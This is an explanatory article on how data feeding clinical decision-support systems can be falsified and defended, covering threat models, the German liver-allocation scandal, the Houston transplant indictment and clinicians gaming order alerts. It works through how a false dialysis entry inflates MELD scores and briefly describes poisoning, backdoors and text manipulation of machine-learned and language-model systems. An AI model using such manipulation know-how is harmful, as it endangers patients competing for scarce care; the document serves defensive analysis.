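# Manipulating the Data Feeds of Clinical Decision-Support Systems, and the Defences

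## How decision-support systems get their data, and what it means to steer them

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that uses patient data to produce a recommendation, score, ranking or alert for a clinical decision. The first such programs date from the 1970s. They were time-consuming to use, connected poorly with other systems and often remained academic projects. Today CDS often runs inside the electronic health record or the software doctors use to write orders. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock et al., 2020) reports that about 40% of US hospitals had an advanced form of CDS by 2017. People and other machines supply most of the data these systems use, so someone who can falsify those data can make the software give bad advice even when it has no faults.

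The simplest CDS consists of IF-THEN rules. When a doctor orders a drug, for example, the ordering software compares it with the patient's other drugs and shows an alert if two of them interact. An alert can depend on a single entry. Sutton and colleagues describe a rule that prompted doctors to vaccinate patients without a spleen, who have a higher risk of infection. The rule looked for the spleen's removal on the problem list, the record's summary of diagnoses. That entry was missing for 71% of the patients with the word "splenectomy" in their record, so the alert could not fire for them, even though nobody had falsified anything.

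A risk score combines several measurements into one number. The MELD score, computed from blood tests and dialysis status, ranks patients waiting for a liver, so a yes/no entry about dialysis affects who gets the next liver.

In a machine-learned model, an algorithm derives the rule from past cases instead of a person writing it. The d-Nav system, for example, predicts insulin doses for people with diabetes from glucose readings that the patient types in or a meter sends through the cloud. By December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,016 devices with machine learning, about three quarters of them in radiology, according to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025). Sutton and colleagues' 2020 statement that this type had yet to reach widespread use is now out of date.

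The newest decision-support systems use language models. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of one such system, AI Consult, at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi that worked with OpenAI on the project. AI Consult runs in the background whenever a clinician finishes typing in a key field such as the diagnosis. It returns a green, yellow or red rating, and the clinician has to acknowledge a red one before going on. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool's input is largely free text, so almost anything a person types in those fields can reach the model.

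### Two values on their way to a clinician

For example, both MELD and many drug-dosing rules use creatinine, a blood value that reflects how well the kidneys work. A nurse draws the blood and labels the tube. An analyser in the laboratory measures the creatinine and passes the number to the laboratory's information system, where staff can check, correct and release it. An integration engine, which routes and translates messages between hospital systems, then sends the result to the electronic record, often in HL7 version 2, an older text-based message standard. The CDS system takes the value from the record, applies its rule or formula, and shows the clinician a dose warning or a rank.

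Different people can change the value at each of these steps. Somebody at the bedside can put the wrong name on the tube. Laboratory staff can edit the number before release. An intruder on the hospital network can alter the message or send a forged one, and anyone with write access to the record can overwrite what arrived. TechTarget's *Behavioral eManipulation*, an article from about 2018 that drew on a trauma surgeon's advice, describes how a team testing US hospitals found a flaw in lobby check-in kiosks. An intruder could use the flaw to reach other systems on the same part of the network, including a bloodwork system.

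A heart-rate reading passes through more machines and fewer people. Electrodes on the skin can detect the heart's electrical activity (an electrocardiogram, or ECG), or an optical sensor can shine light into the skin and track the change in blood volume at each beat (photoplethysmography, or PPG). Most wearables use PPG because it is cheap. *Sensors for Context-Aware Smart Healthcare* (Batista, Moncusi and colleagues, 2021) notes that skin pigmentation, surroundings and the way of measuring all affect its accuracy, so wrong values are common even without an attacker.

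In intensive care, a bedside monitor turns the signal into a rate and sends it to a central station and the patient's record. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, 2026), a set of tests for attacks on networked monitors, assumes an attacker who can read and modify the signal in transit along this path. The weakest attacker controls one stream, such as the pulse oximeter's, but not the ECG. The strongest controls both and keeps them consistent with each other.

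In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi trace a longer route for data from a patient monitored at home. The reading goes from the sensor to a controller, then to the patient's phone and on to the hospital's central system, which queries a machine-learning model and passes the prediction to staff. Someone who tampers with the query between the central system and the model doesn't change the patient's record, so a doctor who looked up the heart rate would see the true value beside a prediction computed from a false one.

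A CDS product can be secure and still receive false data through something connected to it. Mitra and colleagues manually reviewed 15 machine-learning devices, along with the phones, glucose meters, cameras and networks around them, and judged 11 susceptible to false data injection. They based that count on known vulnerabilities and possible entry points, and did not carry out attacks. They also cite a study of adverse-event reports in which over 80% of the events involved missing or erroneous data capture. Those reports were of malfunctions, and they suggest that a malicious reading would arrive among many accidental errors.

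### The attack as a substitution

If x is the input an honest and accurate feed would deliver, and f is the function the CDS system applies to its input, then the clinician ordinarily sees f(x). In the attacks discussed here, someone replaces x with x' but leaves f unchanged, so the clinician sees f(x').

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins use a standard definition of extreme tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat: more than 140 beats a minute for seventeen beats in a row. With a heart-rate alarm that follows this rule, f(x) is "alarm" if the patient's heart rate stays at 150. If the feed carries 130 instead, f(x') is "no alarm", and the monitor has still applied its rule correctly.

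Their formal model also distinguishes an attack from a patient getting worse. Let S be the patient's physiological state, ε the sensor's noise and h the sensor, so that the reading is x = h(S, ε). A genuine clinical event changes S, which changes the reading. An attack sets the reading to x' without changing S. Because the two can produce the same number, it is useful to ask whether the alarm would have sounded on the untouched reading. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins inject their attacks into real recordings and keep the originals, so they can answer this by comparing f(x) with f(x'), but a hospital under attack may have only x'.

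For the substitution to do its work, three conditions have to hold:

- x' moves the output across a decision threshold, so that f(x') calls for a different action from f(x);
- x' passes whatever checks stand between the feed and the clinician;
- someone, or some machine, acts on f(x').

The chance of success is then a product:

P(success) = P(crosses) × P(passes, given that it crosses) × P(acted on, given both)

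A defence that halves any one factor halves the whole, provided the others stay put.

Many falsifications have no effect because they don't move a value across the threshold that changes the system's output. If a tachycardia alarm is set at 140 beats per minute, raising a recorded heart rate from 100 to 130 changes nothing, while lowering one from 145 to 138 silences the alarm. The system is therefore easiest to steer for patients whose values are already near the threshold. A ranking such as a transplant list has no fixed threshold, so a false score changes a patient's place only if it crosses the score of the next patient.

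A larger change to the data is more likely to cross the threshold that flips the output, but it is also more likely to look wrong and fail the checks. *ROAST* (2026), a paper on training detectors for such attacks, assumes the attacker handles this by keeping the altered vital signs within physiologically feasible ranges. In its example, a blood glucose system suggests an insulin dose that the patient does not need.

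TechTarget's article argues that a physician is unlikely to question a monitor or a laboratory result unless it is unusually far from what they expect. It also counts the medical knowledge an attacker needs as a mitigating factor. Understanding a clinical workflow well enough to exploit it normally takes years of training. Staff already have that training, so the need for it protects less against them than against outsiders.

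Data also counts as "acted on" when it leads staff to do nothing. *DSTAN-Med* (2026), another paper on detecting false data from medical devices, distinguishes a covert attack, which hides a real alarm by keeping readings below the alert threshold, from a disruptive one, which produces spurious alerts until clinicians stop trusting the monitor. A disruptive attack fits the three conditions awkwardly, because staff may well recognise each false alarm, and the harm comes later, when they ignore a true one.

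### Three kinds of falsehood

Suppose a patient's creatinine is 1.0 milligrams per decilitre but the record shows 3.0. This could have happened in three different ways. The laboratory may have sent 1.0, and someone changed the message in transit. The laboratory may have sent nothing, and an intruder posing as the laboratory supplied 3.0. Or an authorised insider whose job includes entering or correcting results may have entered 3.0 knowing it was false. In each case, the CDS system receives the same number and computes the same f(x').

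The difference determines whether a digital signature can detect the attack. A digital signature is a cryptographic value showing that data came from the holder of a particular key and have not changed since signing. If the laboratory signs its results and the receiver checks the signatures, an altered value fails the check, and an impostor without the key cannot produce a valid signature. The insider's 3.0 passes because the genuine source sent it. Only other evidence can expose it, such as a second blood sample, an earlier result or the dialysis unit's records.

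Some attacks do not fit neatly into one category. In a replay, the attacker resends genuine earlier data as if it were current, so the signature is authentic but the apparent time is false. If an attacker takes over a monitor and its key, the false data they send appears to any receiver to come from a genuine source. The terminology also varies between papers. "Spoofing" here means posing as a trusted source, but Ugwuabonyi and Perkins use it for injected values outside a plausible range.

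### Changing the rules, or the training data

In one well-known American case of corrupted CDS, the fault lay in f, and the patient data may have been accurate. Practice Fusion, a health-record software company, agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create a "pain" alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department funded the payment and gave input on the alert's design.

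The civil part of the settlement covered thirteen more sponsored alerts. The government alleged, with no finding of liability, that drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind these alerts, set the criteria for showing them and in some cases drafted the wording. The opioid maker was Purdue Pharma, which pleaded guilty in November 2020. It made the payments from April to December 2016, and its chairman admitted in court that one purpose of the prompt was to increase opioid sales (U.S. Department of Justice, *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*). According to Justice Department data reported by NPR (2020), doctors who saw the prompts prescribed more opioids, sometimes to patients who did not need them.

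No check on incoming data would have caught this, so the remedies have to come from whoever inspects and approves the rules. In an opinion piece summarised by Managed Healthcare Executive, officials from the US health department's inspector general's office say they want buyers to make vendors attest that commercial interests have not biased their tools. They add that paying a vendor to alter an algorithm can count as a criminal kickback.

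Corrupting the training data of a machine-learned model also changes f, but at an earlier stage. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this poisoning. They distinguish it from evasion, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model but not the model itself. Backdoor attacks can involve both, since they generally need a pattern planted in training and the same pattern in a later input. Poisoning in healthcare is still known largely through analysis. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* sets out eight scenarios and states that none is based on a documented incident.

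### Who would do it, and why

Authorised insiders have the easiest access, because they need no technical skill and leave no trace of a break-in. Their motives can be mixed. Doctors who falsified entries to move their own patients up a transplant list helped those patients at the expense of others they did not see. Other insiders may only want to get past an alert that is slowing them down.

*Rebirth of Distributed AI*, a review of health research, relays the argument that insurers will come to rely on models to decide reimbursement claims worth billions of dollars, so many parties would gain financially by influencing the outputs. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks on eye-disease models, reports a related hypothetical from Finlayson and colleagues, in which guidelines require coverage of a procedure once a patient meets set criteria. A provider who wants the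 payment then has a reason to make the input meet those criteria. Neither review offers these arguments about incentives as evidence that such fraud is happening.

Outsiders must first gain access. Mitra and colleagues cite an FBI notice that about 53% of connected medical and other networked devices in hospitals have known critical vulnerabilities. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) considers attackers who connect directly to health systems exposed on the internet and use what they find to blackmail patients or hospitals. If these attackers can also change data, such as a medication dose, they could physically harm patients. Extortion through altered records is a fairly short extrapolation from the familiar practice of extortion through stolen ones.

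The attacker may be someone the victim knows. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) describes an abuser who gains access by owning the victim's device or by making threats, then alters past glucose readings so that they no longer match the victim's symptoms, to make the victim doubt their own body. This is again a modelled scenario. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins describe real integrity attacks on networked medical devices as uncommon, which should temper estimates of the risk from outsiders.

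Several teams have tried to list the threats systematically. Hamel, Zarcu and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarding Healthcare*, analysed CDS itself, combining diagrams of its data flows with profiles of likely attackers and STRIDE. STRIDE is a Microsoft checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying what one did), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Jaal and Bahsi applied it to their home-monitoring system and found 18 threats to the machine-learning parts, ten conventional and eight specific to machine learning. Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, applied it to a language model and had to add a category of "conversational" threats, meaning manipulation through the text the model takes in.

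These analyses handle altered values and impostors well, but have more trouble with insiders. STRIDE treats a doctor as an external entity, to whom only spoofing (someone impersonates the doctor) and repudiation (the doctor later denies an action) apply. It has no category for a doctor who logs in under their own name and enters false information. When Jaal and Bahsi showed their results to four outside experts, one asked for rogue employees to be covered and another asked for insider threats.

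## False status flags in organ allocation

The best-documented cases of insiders manipulating a clinical system come from organ transplantation, and the two described here did not involve breaking into a computer. Doctors at several German hospitals moved their own patients up the liver waiting list by falsifying the data used to rank them, for example by reporting dialysis that had not taken place. In Houston, federal prosecutors accuse a surgeon of entering criteria that prevented patients from being offered any liver.

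### Filters, then a ranking

When a donor liver becomes available, a matching program works out which patients to offer it to, and in what order. It first removes patients whose hospital has marked them inactive and patients with an incompatible blood group. Doctors also set donor-acceptance criteria for each patient, such as a range of donor ages and weights, and the program removes anyone whose criteria the donor does not meet. Doctors set these criteria because a small patient may have no room for a large liver, and a surgeon may prefer to wait for a younger donor if the patient is stable.

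The program then ranks the remaining patients. Those with sudden liver failure generally come first. Most others follow in order of their MELD score, adjusted for factors such as distance from the donor hospital. Some patients with liver cancer get extra points because their blood tests understate the danger they are in.

To move a patient up this ranking, someone has to add enough points to overtake the patients above. Keeping a patient from getting a liver is easier, because one failed filter is enough, whatever the patient's score. A dying patient with the maximum score of 40 gets no offers if the acceptance criteria rule out every donor.

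### What a dialysis entry is worth

MELD stands for Model for End-Stage Liver Disease. The original formula uses three blood values:

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a yellow pigment that builds up when the liver fails to clear it. INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is the kidney value from the earlier examples. Bilirubin and creatinine are measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl). For allocation, values below 1 count as 1, creatinine values above 4.0 count as 4.0, and the program rounds the result to a whole number.

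Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a patient whose kidneys have failed can have a fairly low reading. To correct for this, the original rule sets the formula's creatinine value to 4.0 for any patient who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week, which means a yes/no entry overrides a laboratory measurement.

Suppose a patient has a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.0, and somebody falsely records dialysis:

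| Term | Honest record | False dialysis entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bilirubin, 3.78 ln(3) | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| INR, 11.2 ln(1.5) | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Creatinine, 9.57 ln(1.0) or 9.57 ln(4.0) | 0 | 13.27 |
| Constant | 6.43 | 6.43 |
| MELD | 15.1, rounded to 15 | 28.4, rounded to 28 |

To gain the same 13 points through bilirubin alone, the falsifier would have to report about 100 mg/dl instead of 3, which would look suspicious. Using INR alone would take a value of about 4.9. The dialysis entry is also harder to contradict from the blood tests, because dialysis can explain a creatinine of 1.0 that would otherwise look odd in someone with failed kidneys.

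The false entry raises the score most for patients with healthy kidneys. If the true creatinine is 3.5, setting it to 4.0 adds only 1.3 points.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which manages the US organ donation system, has since revised MELD. The new version, MELD 3.0, took effect on 13 July 2023, according to OPTN's *Notices of Implemented Actions*. It also counts sodium, albumin (a blood protein made by the liver) and sex. It caps creatinine at 3.0 and assigns that value to a patient who has had two dialysis sessions, or 24 hours of continuous dialysis, in the past week. For a man with the blood values above and normal sodium and albumin, a false dialysis entry now raises the score from 15 to 27. If his albumin is a low 2.5, the score rises from 17 to 27. A false entry adds less than it did under the old formula, but it still adds ten points or more for many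 patients.

Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in Germany and seven other European countries, used the original formula with the 4.0 rule at the time of the German scandal. reMELD-Na, a version of the score refitted to patients in its region, caps creatinine at 2.5, which would further reduce the gain from a false entry.

### The German scandal

The scandal became public in 2012. An anonymous caller had told the German Organ Transplantation Foundation about illicit practices at the university hospital in Göttingen, and the foundation had alerted the commission that audits transplant medicine for the German Medical Association. According to Rehsmann's *A revealing scandal* (2023), the investigators found that the hospital had sent Eurotransplant false patient data, including reports of dialysis for patients who were not receiving it. They also found that it had listed patients whose tumours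 exceeded the accepted limits, and that several others had received livers without the six months of abstinence from alcohol that the rules then required.

For a year or two before the call, people at the annual meetings of the German transplant society had been passing on rumours of manipulation, according to Zeier (2021), in *The Silence of Organizations*. Zeier, who heads the kidney department at Heidelberg's university hospital, blames the silence partly on hierarchy. When the head of a programme entered the data, the other staff did not dare to report irregularities, and the hospitals had no ombudsman or whistleblowing system. Few people outside the specialty knew enough to recognise a false entry.

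The commission then examined the liver transplants that all 24 German programmes carried out in 2010 and 2011. According to DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*, the commission's September 2013 report named four centres with serious violations: Göttingen, Leipzig, Münster and the Rechts der Isar hospital in Munich. The examiners saw signs of systematic and deliberate misstatement of both laboratory results and dialysis data at these centres.

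Rehsmann reports that 75% of the cases examined in Göttingen involved falsified records. At the anonymised hospital where Rehsmann did fieldwork, the commission judged 32% of cases to have been manipulated. Both percentages include breaches of the tumour and alcohol rules, so they do not measure how often dialysis entries were falsified. Rehsmann notes that many of the cases would not count as violations under today's rules. According to Zeier, the criminal investigation in Göttingen concentrated on 26 of the 91 cases from 2010 and 2011.

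Zeier attributes the doctors' manipulation mainly to the shortage of organs. Doctors were caring for patients close to death and could get them a liver sooner by changing a number. Zeier even says that with enough donors the risk of manipulation would vanish immediately. Rehsmann gives more weight to prestige. The director of the transplant clinic in the fieldwork said that colleagues elsewhere always asked how many operations a surgeon had done and never how many patients had survived. The director also said that the hospital's board had wanted more operations and hired a new surgeon to provide them. The clinic went from 47 liver transplants a year to 85 in the year the fraud came to light.

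The sociological studies that Rehsmann cites fit the second account better. They found manipulation at clinics that already had a good standing, and none at clinics struggling to reach the minimum number of transplants. Money seems to have mattered less. Rehsmann mentions financial incentives in Göttingen but calls them rare, and Zeier says financial benefits to doctors or clinics usually could not be shown.

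### Why the courts acquitted the surgeon

Prosecutors charged Göttingen's former head of transplant surgery with eleven counts of attempted manslaughter, arguing that the false data had put the surgeon's patients ahead of eleven people in greater need. The surgeon also faced three counts of bodily harm resulting in death, over patients who died after transplants that prosecutors considered unnecessary and inadequately explained to them. Prosecutors sought eight years in prison and a permanent ban from practising medicine. The Göttingen court acquitted the surgeon of all charges on 6 May 2015, as Deutsche Welle's *Organ transplant doctor acquitted* (2015) reports.

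The Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. Rehsmann gives several reasons for the outcome:

- Falsifying these data was not a criminal offence when the surgeon did it.
- Nobody could establish whether patients had died as a result.
- The surgeon had broken the German Medical Association's guidelines, but those were not legally binding at the time.
- The courts also held some of the guidelines unconstitutional, including the six-month alcohol rule, because it shut people out of life-saving treatment.

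The acquittal was no endorsement. According to DRZE, the Göttingen court openly disapproved of the surgeon's conduct.

Harm is difficult to prove in other cases too, not just in this trial. If a false score moves patient A ahead of patient B, B may take the next suitable liver, which would otherwise have gone to C, and the delay spreads down the list. To prove that the false entry killed B, a prosecutor has to show that B's doctors would have accepted the first liver, that B would have survived the operation, and that B died because of the wait. Each of these is uncertain for a very sick person. An offence of falsifying the record avoids the problem because the prosecutor only has to prove the false entry.

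Rehsmann writes that German lawmakers made improper documentation a criminal offence under the national transplant law from 2013. The change came too late for the Göttingen case.

### Audits and second signatures

Parliament had already changed the rules so that, from July 2012, the commission could inspect a transplant centre without any suspicion. Until then it had visited only for a particular reason. *Manipulation of medical patient data in organ transplantation as attempted homicide?* (Verrel, 2020) describes regular monitoring of all German centres since 2012. The Medical Association also extended its audits to kidney, pancreas, heart and lung programmes, and Zeier reports that these audits found irregularities too, for example in heart and lung transplantation.

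An audit of this kind compares what the hospital reported to Eurotransplant with the hospital's own records. If a patient was on dialysis, the dialysis unit should have a log of the times, machines and staff for each session. One person can falsify an entry in the allocation database in a few seconds, but forging a consistent set of records across a hospital takes more work and probably more people. By the time auditors find a false entry, the liver has already been transplanted, so audits have to work mainly by making doctors expect to get caught.

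The other reforms apply before the organ is allocated. Until 2012 a single doctor could put a patient on the list. Rehsmann reports that this decision now belongs to a committee that must include doctors who are not treating the patient. Zeier adds that treating doctors no longer have access to the Eurotransplant database, and that in most centres only transplant coordinators enter the data. Hospitals call this the "more-eye principle", meaning that more than one person has to see an important entry. Leipzig also had its laboratory verify the values in MELD requests.

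A second signature helps only if the second person looks at independent evidence and is willing to object. A coordinator who copies "on dialysis" from a form that the surgeon filled in will pass on the surgeon's lie. A junior doctor may see that the claim is false and sign anyway. Zeier cites research by the sociologist Markus Pohlmann and colleagues in which transplant staff tended to follow their department head's instructions over official guidelines. That is a good reason to bring in someone from outside the surgeon's department, as the German committees do, and have them check the dialysis unit's own log. A digital signature on the entry could not replace this check, because it would only confirm that the surgeon's hospital had sent the entry.

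There is little evidence that the reforms reduced falsification. Zeier writes that repeated certification by outside consultants has led to "a significant improvement", but gives no rates from before and after. The discovery of irregularities in heart and lung programmes shows that the audits can find problems, but gives little indication of whether problems were becoming rarer, because the auditors had started looking where nobody had looked before. The reforms were also introduced at almost the same time, so even a clear decline would be hard to attribute to any one of them.

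Organ donation in Germany fell after the scandal. DRZE reports 459 deceased donors in the first half of 2013, compared with between 548 and 667 in the same months of previous years. Deutsche Welle reports that transplants fell by almost 13% in 2012 and more than 16% in 2013, before the number stabilised in 2014. Many people attribute the fall to a loss of trust, although Verrel notes that donations were already declining before the scandal. According to Rehsmann, few people thought the main reason for the low number of donations was structural problems at the clinics, where health care staff were sceptical about transplants or did not support them. If lost trust explains even part of the fall, the doctors who wanted livers for their own patients helped to reduce the supply of organs for all patients.

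### Houston: active on the list, without offers

John Stevenson Bynon Jr., the defendant in the Houston case, directed abdominal organ transplantation and was surgical director for liver transplantation at Memorial Hermann's hospital in the Texas Medical Center. On 14 January 2026, a federal grand jury indicted him on five counts of making false statements in health care matters, each carrying up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. He has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent unless convicted.

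Prosecutors say Bynon's patients were active on the liver waiting list run by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), but that he entered false statements that made them "functionally ineligible" for a donor organ. Many allegedly stayed that way for months. The patients, their families and other members of their medical teams did not know, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas (*Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records*).

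The alleged method was to enter donor-acceptance criteria that no donor could meet. Law & Crime's *'Toying with them'* relays a 2024 New York Times report that one patient at the hospital was listed as able to accept a liver only from a toddler weighing 300 pounds. The program would therefore exclude that patient from every match. Sanjay Kulkarni, vice chair of the national transplant system's ethics committee, told the newspaper that such patients are technically on the list but "functionally inactive". A colleague who checked only whether the patient was active would have seen nothing wrong.

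The charges cover five patients and changes allegedly made between March 2023 and March 2024. Newsday gives their outcomes:

- One patient could receive no offers for about 149 days, and died under Bynon's care in February 2024.
- Another could receive none for about 69 days, and died in December 2023 during surgery to receive a new liver.
- A third, who needed a transplant urgently, died in December 2023, two days after Bynon allegedly entered the false criteria.
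- Two others went to different hospitals and received successful transplants there.

These outcomes do not show that the criteria caused the three deaths. The patients were seriously ill, and it is hard to know which livers they would have been offered or whether they would have survived a transplant. Prosecutors in Göttingen had the same problem with the patients further down the list. The Houston charges avoid this problem because they allege false statements, not homicide. The Houston prosecutors also allege that Medicare, the public health insurer, kept paying for care as if the patients could receive offers.

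Bynon's lawyer, Samy Khalil, says that everything Bynon did was lawful and in good faith. In a motion to dismiss the case, Bynon acknowledges changing the acceptance criteria for the five patients, according to ABC13's *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records says he did it* (2026). He says they were not healthy enough for a transplant and that he kept them active until they improved. He also argues that the changes were consistent with UNOS guidance issued during the COVID-19 pandemic.

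The dispute is more about what the entries meant than about what he entered. A dialysis entry records whether the patient had two sessions in the past week, which is a fact, whereas an acceptance criterion is partly a clinical judgement about which livers a surgeon would use for a patient. A judgement is harder to call false, although a requirement that no donor can meet no longer looks like a judgement about donors.

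Hospitals could already make patients inactive on the waiting list if they were too ill for surgery. OPTN's *Require Patient Notification for Waitlist Status Changes* (2025) reports that "temporarily too sick" was the recorded reason for nearly 23% of inactive liver registrations on the last day of 2022. This option makes a workaround harder to justify, but liver patients do not accrue waiting time while inactive, so keeping them active could have had some benefit for them. Neither point explains why the patients and their care teams allegedly did not know about the workaround.

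The pandemic argument has some support, because OPTN adopted emergency measures in March and April 2020, including one on candidates' data. But the federal public health emergency ended in May 2023, early in the period the charges cover. In spring 2026 OPTN announced a working group to clarify when hospitals should use inactive status and to standardise data entry, which suggests that practice had not been uniform.

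According to an unsigned account on Puresource News, prosecutors said at a hearing on the motion to dismiss that Bynon's arguments were for a jury to consider, and the judge did not rule immediately. At that time, the trial was due to begin on 22 June. The latest reported stage is a further appearance in federal court, expected on 20 August (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, 2026, *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records*). Three civil cases are also pending against Bynon.

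The hospital shut its liver and kidney transplant programmes in April 2024 and reopened them a year later. In February 2025 OPTN declared it a member "not in good standing", the most severe action the network can take.

If the allegations are true, Zeier's remedy for Germany, more donor organs, would not have helped here, because a patient whose criteria exclude every donor would still match none of them.

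### Telling patients where they stand

US transplant policy requires hospitals to write to patients when they join the waiting list and when they leave it for a reason other than transplant or death. It has not required hospitals to tell patients when they become inactive. In August 2025 OPTN proposed requiring hospitals to notify patients within 10 business days of any change from active to inactive or back.

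This would affect many people. Between 2013 and 2022, about 20 to 25% of patients on the liver, heart and lung transplant lists were inactive at any one time, as were 40 to 46% of those on the kidney list. Some were inactive because of an unfinished test or an insurance problem that they might have resolved had they known about it.

Hospitals' main objection has been the paperwork, which also sank a similar proposal in 2014. Liver patients averaged 15 status changes a year in 2022, so a programme with ten such patients would have to send 150 notices a year. Most regional meetings supported the idea in the public comments that OPTN published, but many participants preferred a phone call or an online portal to a letter. Some also warned that hospitals might avoid the notices by putting patients on informal "internal holds", keeping them active on the national list while turning down offers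 or otherwise passing them over.

The proposed notice would not have revealed what prosecutors allege in Houston, because those patients were active and had no change of status to report. To cover such cases, a hospital would have to tell patients when it changed their acceptance criteria and explain in plain language how many donors the new criteria exclude. OPTN's list of policies implemented up to November 2025 does not include the patient-notification rule.

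OPTN's working group is also considering "front-end validation checks", which would test each entry as it is typed. A check that compared donor age with donor weight would catch criteria that call for a 300-pound toddler. It would be less effective against a narrow range of ordinary ages and weights that almost no donor fits. Monitoring the matching program's output may work better in those cases. The program could alert someone outside the surgical team when the acceptance criteria have excluded an active patient with a high score from every match for two weeks. Some alerts would be false alarms, since some patients really are hard to match, but a reviewer could look at the criteria and ask why they were set that way.

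Two other recent US rules could make it easier for staff to speak up. In January 2024, OPTN began requiring hospitals to report certain patient safety events, and in July 2024 it introduced a code of conduct with protections for whistleblowers. Those protections may matter as much as any software check, since the Göttingen case was exposed by an anonymous phone call.

### Changing the treatment instead of the record

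A doctor can also raise a patient's priority without writing anything false. The usual example is the change to heart allocation in the United States in October 2018, when OPTN replaced its three urgency levels for adults with six and tied many of them to the patient's treatment. A patient in shock from heart failure could qualify for status 2, the second most urgent level, if they were on a balloon pump, a device threaded into the main artery to help the heart. A patient on drugs to strengthen the heartbeat would usually rank lower.

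After the change, US centres used balloon pumps much more often in patients waiting for a heart. Some of these patients will have needed the pump, and the new rules may have brought sicker people to transplant sooner, as intended. But doctors now also had a reason to choose the pump for patients who could manage on drugs. The two kinds of case are hard to tell apart in national data, which show the treatment each patient had but not the one the doctor would have chosen under the old rules.

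Liver doctors make similar choices when they time and limit the treatment of liver tumours, according to Rehsmann. A patient gets extra points for a single tumour of two to five centimetres, or for up to three tumours under three centimetres, so a patient can lose a place if treatment shrinks a tumour too far. For someone who urgently needs a liver, it may even be better to delay treating kidney failure, because failing kidneys raise the score. Liver specialists told Rehsmann that the ethical line was "slippery", and Rehsmann calls this kind of tinkering a normal part of transplant medicine.

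Unlike in falsification, the data here are true. In the notation used earlier, the doctor changes the patient's state S, and the reading x changes with it. With a false dialysis entry, S stays the same and somebody replaces x with x'. The person who loses a place in the queue may be no better off, but the difference matters a great deal for detection. An auditor who compares the heart patient's record with the bedside will find a real balloon pump, and a second doctor can honestly sign the form.

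Treatment choices can also physically harm the patient whom the doctor is trying to help. A balloon pump can cause bleeding, infection and damage to a leg's blood supply, and these risks limit how far a doctor will go. Falsely reporting a pump doesn't expose the patient to them.

A doctor could give a liver patient two dialysis sessions that the patient does not need and then record them truthfully. The dialysis unit's log would support the entry, so an auditor would have to ask whether another kidney specialist would have ordered the treatment. Doctors can disagree about that in good faith, which makes misconduct much harder to prove.

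Rule-makers can respond by giving less weight to the treatment alone. An OPTN policy that took effect in September 2025 amended the requirements for status 2 devices. Hospitals generally have to show that drugs have failed, or that the patient cannot take them, before a balloon pump qualifies the patient for status 2. This reduces the incentive to go straight to the device, but it also means someone has to check the hospital's claim that the drugs did not work.

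## False answers and priority labels entered to get past an alert

The transplant doctors falsified entries to get something scarce for a patient. Clinicians also enter false data for the more ordinary purpose of finishing an order. Hospital software often shows an alert that stays on the screen until they respond, or requires a form before it accepts an order. The software can't examine the patient, so it checks the order against what the clinician types. A doctor who has already decided on a scan and knows which answer lets the order through can save time by giving that answer, whether or not it is true.

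Here the same clinician enters x' and reads f(x'), in the notation used earlier. The clinician chose what to do before opening the form, so nobody has to be deceived into acting on the software's advice.

### Typed blood results and the laboratory's own

The clearest measurement comes from the emergency department of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Doctors there used an order form for CT angiography, a scan that can find a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) but exposes the patient to radiation and contrast dye. Ridley, in *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support software*, describes how the form worked:

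- The doctor first entered the items of the Wells score, which adds up points for signs of a clot, such as a fast heart rate or recent surgery. A high score let the order through.
- If the score was low, the software used the D-dimer result that the doctor had typed in. D-dimer is a fragment that clots release as they dissolve, and a low-risk patient with a normal level is very unlikely to have a clot. An elevated result let the order through, while a normal one brought up advice not to scan.
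- If there was no result yet, the software recommended ordering the test or waiting for it.

In *Examining clinical decision support integrity*, Gupta and Raja (2014) compared the D-dimer results that doctors had to type in with those the laboratory already held. Of 1,296 patients with CT orders for suspected clots in 2011, 1,175 (90.7%) had an accurate entry. In 55 orders (4.2%), the wrong entry prevented an alert.

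According to Ridley, in 15 of those 55 orders the doctor entered "elevated" although the laboratory had already returned a normal result. In the other 40, the doctor said nobody had ordered a D-dimer, although the laboratory returned a normal one. Doctors later cancelled 21 of the 55 scans, and the other 34 showed no clot.

The study did not examine motive. The 15 "elevated" entries look the most suspicious, though a hurried doctor can misread a result or look at the wrong patient's. The 40 "not ordered" entries may be more innocent, because a colleague could have ordered the test without telling the doctor who filled in the form. Doctors made 43 of the 121 total errors before the result was available.

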